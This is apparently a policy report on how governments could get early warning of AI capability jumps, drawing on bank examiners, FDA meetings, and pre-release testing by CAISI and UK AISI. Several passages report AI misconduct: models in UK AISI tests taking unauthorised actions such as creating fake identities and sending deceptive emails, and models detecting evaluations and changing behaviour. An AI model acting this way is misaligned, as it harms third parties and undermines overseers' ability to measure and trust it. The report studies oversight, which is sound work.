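The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

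Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st of that month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

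The accord's main weakness for early warning is that its reports go no further than the board. An external auditor hired by the company is closer to the accounting firm that checks a bank's accounts than to a government examiner, and banks have both for good reason. KPMG approved SVB's accounts two weeks before the bank failed, but an accountant's opinion covers whether the accounts are fair, not whether depositors are about to leave. Similarly, an AI company's auditor could truthfully report that the company's controls were working while its newest model made a jump in capability that no official had heard about. The accord could become a useful channel if auditors had to tell CAISI when the controls in the first layer detected a jump.

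### What METR saw that the public did not

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an internal version and a redacted public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

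The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the published version would therefore have been too confident in the company's safeguards. This is direct evidence that confidential access is valuable, although it rests on three reviewers' judgement of one report. A capability jump could also remove their reason for agreeing with Anthropic.

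Jurkovic and colleagues did their review before the embedded team had its access, and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review that drew on much more internal data, came closer to an early warning. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from automated AI research were low with the models of 15 July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

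METR published that on 5 November, 113 days later. A government that relied on the published review would have learned of the possibility far too late to prepare for those models. The delay was not the reviewers' fault, because their job was to assess a company's past report for the public. An examiner with a duty to tell the government could have passed on the same doubt as soon as it arose.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Bank supervisors compare banks with one another, because a practice that looks normal at one bank may look reckless next to what its competitors do. An AI examiner with access to several developers could compare their unreleased models in the same way, which no single company can do.

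### What an AI examiner would lack

The table compares a bank examiner with two possible AI examiners under current US law. The middle column covers a case in which a company has agreed to let CAISI staff in.

| | Bank examiner | CAISI staff inside a company | METR inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Statute | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| If the company lies | A crime | Generally a crime, as with any federal agency | At most a breach of contract |
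| If it refuses a document | Orders and fines | No penalty | No penalty, though METR can object publicly |
| If it ignores a finding | Orders, fines and limits on growth | No penalty | Published criticism |
| Secrecy | Exemption 8 and the examination privilege | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Contract, with redactions |

The gap in secrecy law could matter as much to companies as the gap in powers does to the government. A developer that showed CAISI its lawyers' assessment of a dangerous model might lose the right to withhold the assessment from people suing the company, because the law that protects banks when they share such documents doesn't cover the developer. The developer would also remain subject to the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair practices, which excludes banks.

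An AI examiner would also lack the standard measures that bank examiners use. Banks report capital and liquidity under common definitions, and examiners have watched hundreds of banks fail. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

Early warning doesn't require every power that bank examiners have, however. Limits on growth and the removal of executives are ways to change a company's behaviour. To learn of a jump in capability in time, a government mainly needs a right of entry that the company can't withdraw, access to training records and test results, and an examiner who is free to report a suspicion the same day. SVB's examiners had equivalent powers but still spent the bank's last seven months preparing a memorandum.

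## Meetings before an application: the FDA

Drug and device makers come to the FDA voluntarily, often years before they have anything to sell, and bring confidential data that nobody ordered them to produce, whereas bank examiners have to go to the companies they oversee. An AI agency would want AI developers to come forward in the same way, so drug and device makers' reasons for doing so are relevant to it.

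### How a drug company gets a meeting

A drug company has to apply to the FDA twice, before it first tests a drug on people in the United States and before it sells the drug. In between, phase 1 trials mostly test safety, phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work and at what dose, and large phase 3 trials produce most of the evidence for approval. Under its August 2026 guidance, the FDA (2026) offers six types of meeting.

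| Type | Typical purpose | Meeting or written answer, from request | When the company's papers are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A stalled programme or an important safety issue | 30 days | With the request |
| B | Before the first human trial, or before applying for approval | 60 days | 30 days before the meeting |
| B (end of phase) | Usually before phase 3 trials | 70 days | 50 days before |
| C | Anything the other types don't cover | 75 days | Usually 47 days before |
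| D | One or two narrow questions | 50 days | With the request |
| INTERACT | A new kind of product, at the earliest stage | 75 days | With the request |

A company that is about to start phase 3 sends the FDA a meeting request with an agenda and no more than ten questions. The FDA replies within 14 days, and will probably refuse if the company has no phase 2 results to show. Otherwise the company sends a package that summarises those results, its main safety concerns and the design of the planned trials. The package should also disclose whether the company changed its measures of success or its analyses partway through a trial.

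FDA staff agree on preliminary answers and send them to the company at least five days before the meeting. The company can then drop the questions that the answers settle, or ask to cancel the meeting. The agency doesn't always welcome a cancellation, because a meeting also lets its staff raise matters that the company didn't ask about, such as the choice of dose.

An FDA official chairs the meeting, and nobody may record it. The agency issues official minutes within 30 days, listing agreements, disagreements and next steps. A company that disputes the minutes can have its objections put in an addendum. The process can take 100 days from request to minutes.

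### Devices, and a meeting where the FDA mostly listens

The FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) describes similar rules for medical devices, but these leave more of the work to the company. In a Pre-Submission, the company asks about a planned study or application and gets written feedback within 70 days. It can also ask for a meeting, which usually takes place between day 70 and day 75 and lasts an hour. The company drafts the minutes within 15 days, and the FDA can correct them.

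The FDA recommends that these requests contain no more than ten questions on three or four topics, and it won't review a company's data before the application.

Device makers can also ask for an Informational Meeting, which the FDA aims to hold within 90 days. The company describes what it is developing, and officials may ask questions but generally give no feedback. The FDA recommends these meetings for devices that differ greatly from existing ones, and for companies that plan several applications in the next 6 to 12 months. Of the FDA's meetings, this one is the closest to an early warning, because its main purpose is to tell the regulator which products are coming.

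### How far the advice binds

Companies don't have to follow the FDA's advice, but a device maker that takes a different approach should explain why in its application. The FDA doesn't promise to approve products that follow the advice, but it intends to stand by its device feedback unless the company's plans change or important new information about safety or effectiveness emerges. If it changes that feedback, it documents the reason and a manager has to agree.

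A drug company that wants a firmer commitment can request a special protocol assessment. The FDA reviews the design of a planned trial and, if it agrees, generally has to keep to that agreement unless an important scientific problem emerges later.

### Why companies come unasked

Companies come to these meetings because they can't sell the product without approval, and a badly designed trial can delay it by years. *Clinical and Regulatory Features of Drugs Not Initially Approved by the FDA* (2013) covers 52 drugs that went before the agency's advisory committees between 2007 and 2009. The FDA turned down 27 of them in the first round. By 2013 it had approved 62 percent of those with initial safety concerns, but only 8 percent of those whose effectiveness was in doubt. Some drugs in the second group didn't work, and no meeting could have changed that. Others may have failed because the trial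 measured the wrong thing, which the FDA could have pointed out beforehand. Even when a second attempt succeeds, resubmission is costly and delays marketing, according to *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues, 2014).

Suppose phase 3 trials cost $200 million, and a meeting lowers the chance that the FDA will reject their design from 20 percent to 15 percent. The meeting is then worth $10 million to the company, before counting any lost sales. If preparing for it costs $500,000, the company doesn't need a legal duty to attend. (The figures are invented.)

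### Whether the meetings work

FDA staff attend many of these meetings each year. The deadlines are goals that the agency negotiated with industry, and it needs enough staff to meet them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering in November from a mass departure of staff the year before, and that the shortage was affecting drug companies.

The FDA says only that early contact on devices "may improve" later applications and shorten reviews. Proving this is difficult, because companies that ask for meetings differ from those that don't. Suppose there are 200 applicants, half of them experienced and half new. The experienced ones win approval in the first round 70 percent of the time and the new ones 30 percent, whether or not they meet the FDA. If 80 of the experienced companies and 40 of the new ones ask for a meeting, 57 percent of the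 companies that met the FDA will win first-round approval, against 40 percent of the rest, a 17-point gap that the meetings did not cause.

The bias can also run the other way. Companies often ask for help because a programme has stalled or a product is unusually hard to assess, and their low success rate would make the meetings look useless or even harmful. The data for devices may also be incomplete, because the FDA links an early meeting to a later application only if the company mentions the meeting in its cover letter. To evaluate its own meetings, an AI agency should give each model a reference number at the first contact and keep it until after release.

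### What companies tell the FDA and what they tell the public

When the FDA decides that it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients knew only what the company chose to announce. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who had access to the letters, studied all 61 applications that first received one between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the letters into separate statements and looked for each statement in the company's press release.

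The press releases contained 93 of the 687 statements, or 14 percent, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Companies included statements about safety and effectiveness hardly more often than the rest. Pharmacy Times (2025) lists some of the more serious omissions. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 19 of the companies mentioned it. The FDA noted higher death rates among treated patients in seven letters, and only one company told the public.

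The 14 percent probably exaggerates the concealment, because it counts minor and major points equally and a press release is much shorter than a regulator's letter. The figure for deaths is harder to excuse. A later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found still less disclosure of letters in which the FDA declines even to review an application. Companies had announced only 16 of 103 letters and 5 percent of the reasons in them.

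The FDA knew about the deaths because companies applying for approval have to submit their trial data, which its own staff analyse. Neither study tested whether companies are frank in early meetings, where they choose what to bring. But both show that a regulator would learn little if it relied on what companies say in public, even when lives are at stake.

### Publishing the letters

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with more than 200 for drugs it later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of these letters were already public. The change became more significant that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly.

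The policy has been unstable ever since. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the FDA paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed drug maker, confirmed the pause in July and resumed within days. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reports that the administration also planned a rule to give the disclosures a firmer legal basis. On 12 November publication seemed to have stopped again, according to Angus Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Yet by 2 December the agency had posted two letters from that same month, and Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) advised companies to read them before writing their own announcements.

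Publishing rejection letters gives companies a reason to be more accurate in public, since Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that shareholders may sue over any discrepancy between a letter and a company's statements. It may also make companies less frank with the FDA. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who advises drug companies, told a conference in June that she was seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from the open dialogue companies used to have in meetings with the agency (Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*). Temkin said companies now worried more about what the minutes would contain, because an agency that could publish rejection letters might publish other documents next.

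This is plausible, although it is one lawyer's impression and her clients have an interest in secrecy. The Federal Reserve removed the names of its contacts before it published the Beige Book, whereas a rejection letter is about one company and one product. The FDA also changed the rules after companies had got used to the old ones. An AI agency could avoid that part of the problem by stating before the first meeting what it will publish and when, and by letting companies propose redactions.

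### What the FDA learns, and what it misses

The FDA learns about new technologies before they reach patients through early meetings with companies. A company can ask for an INTERACT meeting after it has chosen a specific product or a strategy for deriving one, but before finishing the animal studies needed for a human trial. If several companies ask about the same new technique, the agency can hire specialists or write guidance before the applications arrive.

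But the company decides when to come and what to ask. It may avoid a question if it expects an unwelcome answer, because the answer will be in the minutes when the company applies. It has no reason to request a meeting about a product it has abandoned, even if the failure revealed a danger that other companies should know about. The FDA also learns less because it limits questions and papers. For example, it discourages full study reports to reduce its staff's reading.

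The FDA can tolerate these gaps because a company that skips every voluntary meeting still has to file an application before testing a drug on people. The agency learns from that filing that the drug exists, and the company must normally wait 30 days before starting the trial, which gives the FDA time to block it.

### An early meeting for AI developers

A large training run would be the equivalent of a phase 3 trial. It is expensive, its outcome is uncertain, and both sides benefit from deciding in advance how to read the results. But the FDA's timetable is far too slow. If the largest runs last three to four months, meeting minutes that arrive 100 days after the request could come when the run is nearly over. If the company delayed the run instead, leaving 100,000 processors idle for 70 days would cost $336 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each processor.

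An AI agency could use the same steps in a fifth of the time.

| Step | FDA, before phase 3 (latest day) | AI agency, before a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks for a meeting | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Agency accepts or refuses | Day 14 | Day 3 |
| Company sends its papers | Day 20 | Day 0, with the request |
| Agency sends preliminary answers | Day 65 | Day 12 |
| Meeting | Day 70 | Day 14 |
| Written record | Day 100 | Day 19 |

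A developer would ask for a meeting at least three weeks before any training run that it expects to produce a model better than its current best. Expected capability is a better trigger than a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have missed some frontier models. The trigger should also cover large reinforcement learning runs on an existing model. The meeting would not delay the run if it took place while the developer was still preparing the data and processors.

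Ten pages would probably be enough for the briefing package. It would give the planned compute and dates, what the developer has changed since its last model, how the developer will protect the new model from theft, and whether staff will use the new model before release. The package should also list every other model the developer is training or using internally. Most importantly, it should forecast how the finished model will score on a few named tests.

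At the meeting, the developer and the regulator would agree on which tests the developer will run on snapshots and which scores it must report promptly. For example, the developer might forecast that the new model will solve between 40 and 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 35 percent for its best public model. They would then agree that the developer must phone the regulator within two days if a snapshot scores above 50 percent.

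A developer could try to avoid such calls by forecasting 80 percent, but that forecast would itself be a warning. The developer could also give a range so wide that no result would fall outside it. The agency should therefore insist on narrow ranges and compare them with the results after each run, so that after several models it knows whose forecasts to trust.

In these meetings, the FDA mostly answers the company's questions. An AI agency looking for early warning needs to ask its own questions, so it should reserve half the meeting for them.

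**The written record.** Within five days the agency would send the developer a page or two listing the forecasts, the agreed tests, any disagreements and who will call whom. This record could follow the FDA's device rules for minutes, which attribute statements to the company or the agency rather than to individuals. An engineer may speak more freely if her name won't appear beside an awkward remark. As the FDA does with device feedback, the agency should stand by what it wrote unless it learns something new, and record why if it changes its position.

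The workload would be small. If five companies each start a large run every four months, the agency would hold 15 of these meetings a year. It would need a few people who understand training runs well enough to notice an implausible forecast.

### Without an approval at the end

A drug company attends these meetings because the FDA can keep its product off the market. For that company, the benefit B in the earlier reporting condition can be most of the product's value. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so a developer that skips the meeting can still launch on schedule, and an AI agency would have to find another source of B.

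The government could offer a developer that came early a reserved place in the queue for government testing, which would reduce the risk of a late delay. It could also provide cleared experts to help choose tests for dangerous skills, and tell the developer whether it was likely to restrict the model. After the sudden export controls of June 2026, that knowledge would be very useful to a company planning a launch. Executive Order 14409 already has a step that lets developers ask about models under development.

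The same controls give companies a reason to avoid meetings, because they would be showing the government what it might want to restrict. A drug company takes a similar risk when it shows the FDA a safety problem, but it would eventually have to disclose the problem to sell the drug, while an AI developer may never have to make such a disclosure. The agency that meets with AI developers should therefore keep its advice separate from its decisions on restrictions as far as it can, or at least promise that a forecast alone will not lead to a restriction.

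These incentives also work only if the developer wants to release the model. A reserved testing slot doesn't motivate a company that plans to keep a model for its own researchers, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Drug regulation does cover internal use, since a company can't lawfully give an untested drug to its own employees without going through the FDA.

Congress could close the gap without creating an approval process for AI. It could require developers to notify the agency at least two weeks before a large training run, much as drug companies must file with the FDA 30 days before a first human trial. The agency would not have the power to stop the run. The meeting could remain voluntary, and most developers would probably attend to explain the papers they had to send.

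## Testing AI models before release

Pre-deployment access lets government testers use a model themselves before its release, instead of relying on forecasts made before a training run, which can be wrong, or on what a developer chooses to show officials in voluntary meetings. This makes disclosure verifiable, because a company can withhold a model from testers but can't easily misreport what it does in front of them.

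### The agreements

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

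On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The arrangement therefore covered five companies, but not Meta. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). That is about two a month since the first agreements.

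The companies take part voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has promised to offer every major model for testing, or how long before release it must do so. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI is also small. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned in July after three months. This turnover will probably make it harder for a company to trust CAISI with a confidential report about something worrying.

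### What the testers receive

Testers can learn much more from some forms of access than from others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms.

With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. A company can make this more useful by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, showing testers the model's written reasoning, or supplying a version never trained to refuse. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten, whatever the task. Testers using the customer version would measure a success rate of 6 percent, while someone who stole the model and removed the refusals would get 60 percent.

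Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. Testers may be able to train the model further on their own data, or read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities save a lot of time when testers are checking for a rare answer. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can check how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

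White-box access lets testers examine and alter everything inside the model, which can reveal abilities that questioning the model misses. Companies worry that testers with this much access could copy the design or even recover the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

One proposal is to give testers grey-box access and substantial background information when a release has a significant capability jump. This is sensible, but nobody can be sure a model has made such a jump until someone has tested it. The company and the testers could agree beforehand that a high score on the company's own tests will entitle the testers to deeper access.

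Testers also benefit from knowing what the company has found. At a minimum, the company can say whether its internal results contradict the testers', as OpenAI did for METR. This takes one sentence and reveals no trade secrets.

### What they test and who sees the results

CAISI focuses on abilities that affect national security. Its agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. UK AISI's work is broader. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists UK AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability, how well the safeguards withstand attack, alignment, and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning.

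A company sees the findings about its own model and can act on them. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

UK AISI also publishes some of its findings. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests with internet access on and important safeguards off, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute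 said they came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 the month before, so this discovery came too late to be an early warning. The tests also showed that testing can cause harm, and the institute is now building better network controls.

Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI may be better at finding them. But CAISI's most serious findings are also the most likely to be classified, so the absence of CAISI findings from a public document is only weak evidence that it found nothing.

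In June 2026 the White House reportedly restricted what CAISI could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two of the president's senior technology officials, asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. His letter cites the Journal as its source for the pause, so it does not independently confirm it.

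The pause was partial. In a July assessment posted on a government website, CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the assessment in August but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

A government can get a private warning without a public report, and there are good reasons not to tell attackers which hacking tasks a new model does best. According to Gizmodo, CAISI was also expected to continue testing and working with other agencies. Without public reports, though, outsiders can't compare CAISI's conclusions before a release with the model's behavior afterwards. Budd also argued that publication helps other researchers, some of whom test the same companies' models.

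A bigger problem for early warning is that the right officials may not use the results. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the days before the June export controls, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose them.

### How long they get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Testers usually get much less time. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing periods and checked some of them by hand. The table shows a selection of these periods for models released since February 2025, mostly from system cards.

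| Model and release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of simulated attacks |
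| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR and SecureBio are private organisations. The two government institutes had about a week or less for testing in every case listed for them. The list may not be typical, because many companies never publish a testing period.

The lead time was also short. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before launch. Testing lasted eight days, until about the 20th, leaving roughly four days to respond to the findings. The lead time for Sonnet 4.5 was seven days. The institutes may have heard about these models earlier through private conversations. If they didn't, OpenAI's voluntary notice about Astra gave the US government more than twice as much time as either test gave the UK government.

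That difference follows from how the method works. A company usually offers a model for testing when it is nearly ready to launch, because an unfinished model is still changing and takes staff time to support. Charnock and colleagues warn that even in 20 business days a model may change so much that the testers' version no longer resembles the released one. The company can also shorten the test by bringing the launch forward. A regulator could partly address this by repeating a few tests on the released model, which CAISI's agreements allow. If the scores are much higher, either the model changed or the earlier test missed something.

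### Why a short test finds too little

A tester can miss an ability by not trying often enough. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success. A hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance, and a thousand will almost certainly produce one. Many attackers need to succeed only once, and some can keep trying for months. Even 30 attempts without a success are consistent with a true success rate of almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

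Longer tasks make it harder to detect rare successes in a short testing period. Suppose testers have 30 hard tasks, each attempt takes eight hours, and the company lets them run 20 attempts at once. In three days of continuous running they can make 180 attempts, or six per task. If the model's success rate on a task is 1 percent, they have a 6 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. In 20 business days, or four weeks, they could make 56 attempts per task, and the chance would rise to 43 percent. These hypothetical figures assume that no runs fail. METR has found that some do, so testers would complete fewer attempts in practice.

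More attempts won't help if the tester uses the model badly. The right tools can greatly raise a model's scores, as UK AISI found on software problems, but testers need time to build them. They also need time to measure how much a model improves when it can think for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows results as a curve over different levels of reasoning effort, because a single score would not show this improvement. A government tester that can run the model only at low effort will see only the low end of the curve.

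OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or more than 9 percent of CAISI's funding for the year. CAISI can't run a search this large for every model unless the companies supply the computing power.

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or adapt old ones. This matters most when capability jumps, because existing tests were built for weaker models and may not cover the new capabilities. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Declining was more honest than reporting no problems on the basis of old tests, but it gave governments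 little to act on.

Models can also notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a good result may partly reflect the test.

Most of the problems with short tests cause testers to miss abilities, so officials should take an alarming result from a one-week test more seriously than a reassuring one. Short tests can also exaggerate danger, for instance when nobody has time to repeat a surprising result.

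### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a federal process for the most capable hacking models, in consultation with the Commerce Department and others. It has four steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capability and choose a threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development exceeds it.
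2. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Keeping the benchmarks secret has an advantage besides security, since a company can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

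The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days would still be within the terms of section 3. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. But the government may get more than 30 days' notice of the public launch, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company used all 30 days and then waited two weeks before general release, the government would have 44 days' notice.

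Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. The government therefore can't use the section to block a release, though it keeps its other powers, such as export controls. In principle, companies risk little by joining the scheme, because a bad test result has no automatic consequence.

Pre-release testing in the US is probably not voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls it a "soft compliance system" and argues that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports her view, reporting that in June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. Such pressure may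 persuade companies to hand over models they have already announced, but it also gives them a reason to keep unannounced models secret.

The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that made a jump in biology or AI research would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements could still cover such a model, so the order supplements them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the evaluations, and it recommends publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. An outside check would probably make the decisions more accurate, but it has to fit within 30 days or less.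 For early warning, it may be better for the NSA to decide quickly and for outsiders to review its decisions afterwards.

The Congressional Research Service warns that if the government collects sensitive details about several companies' best models, its computer systems become a more attractive target for spies. Testing on the companies' premises would reduce that risk.

### The unpublished framework

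On 3 August the White House said the framework for this process was finished, but it would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through it with more than ten companies the next day. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

The known details come from people familiar with the meeting. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but one source said neither term was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be excluded. A mixed group of administration officials would review the models, and the government would hold them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

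Two reported details could delay warnings. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early snapshots. This makes the results more accurate, since the government tests nearly the same model that customers will get, but regulators lose weeks of notice. The company's own employees would have limited access to a model during the review, according to an Axios report that Nolan quotes. If that means researchers must stop using their best model for up to 30 days, the company has a strong reason to submit it as late as possible.

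The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president on 9 September to ask that the framework be published. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

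The administration has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmarks and the exact threshold. Publishing the threshold would show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials most, and a company could keep a model just below it. It is much harder to justify keeping the procedure secret. A developer that was not at the meeting can't know when to submit a model, what protection its secrets will get or what may happen afterwards. It may not know whom to call. In May CAISI was the industry's primary point of contact, but according to 高 the White House had put no single department or official in charge by August. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading the work together.

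### Who tests first

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading American companies have let it test models before release ever since. That access became uncertain in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, although it had given access to similar American organisations.

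Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

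The American government has an understandable interest in testing models first. Each additional tester is another place from which a model or its secrets could leak, and a government's first duty is to protect its own hospitals and power grids. But the American and British governments largely depend on the same software, so a flaw that UK AISI finds in a browser or operating system usually affects American computers too. UK AISI is also the larger institute, and it has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing. Delaying UK AISI's tests could therefore deprive American officials of findings they would otherwise have before launch.

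Testing one after the other also takes longer. If each institute needed 20 business days, testing would take eight weeks instead of four. A company with a launch date would probably not wait, and the second institute would get whatever days were left before the launch.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies had not commented when Reuters published. The report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, so Britain's access to the newest American models was in doubt for longer than most of the tests in the table lasted. Other governments that rely on foreign companies are also vulnerable, because the companies' home government can cut off access at short notice.

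### Models that nobody plans to release

The order's period of up to 30 days ends on the date a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. A model that a developer intends to keep for its own staff has no such date. The America First Policy Institute concludes that the order's access and testing scheme applies only to models planned for release. Developers can ask about models "under development", but it is unclear whether the government could then test them, or at what stage. The reported instruction to submit launch-ready models makes testing during development less likely.

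Anthropic, for example, could have followed the order to the letter without ever showing its internal Model 2 to a government tester.

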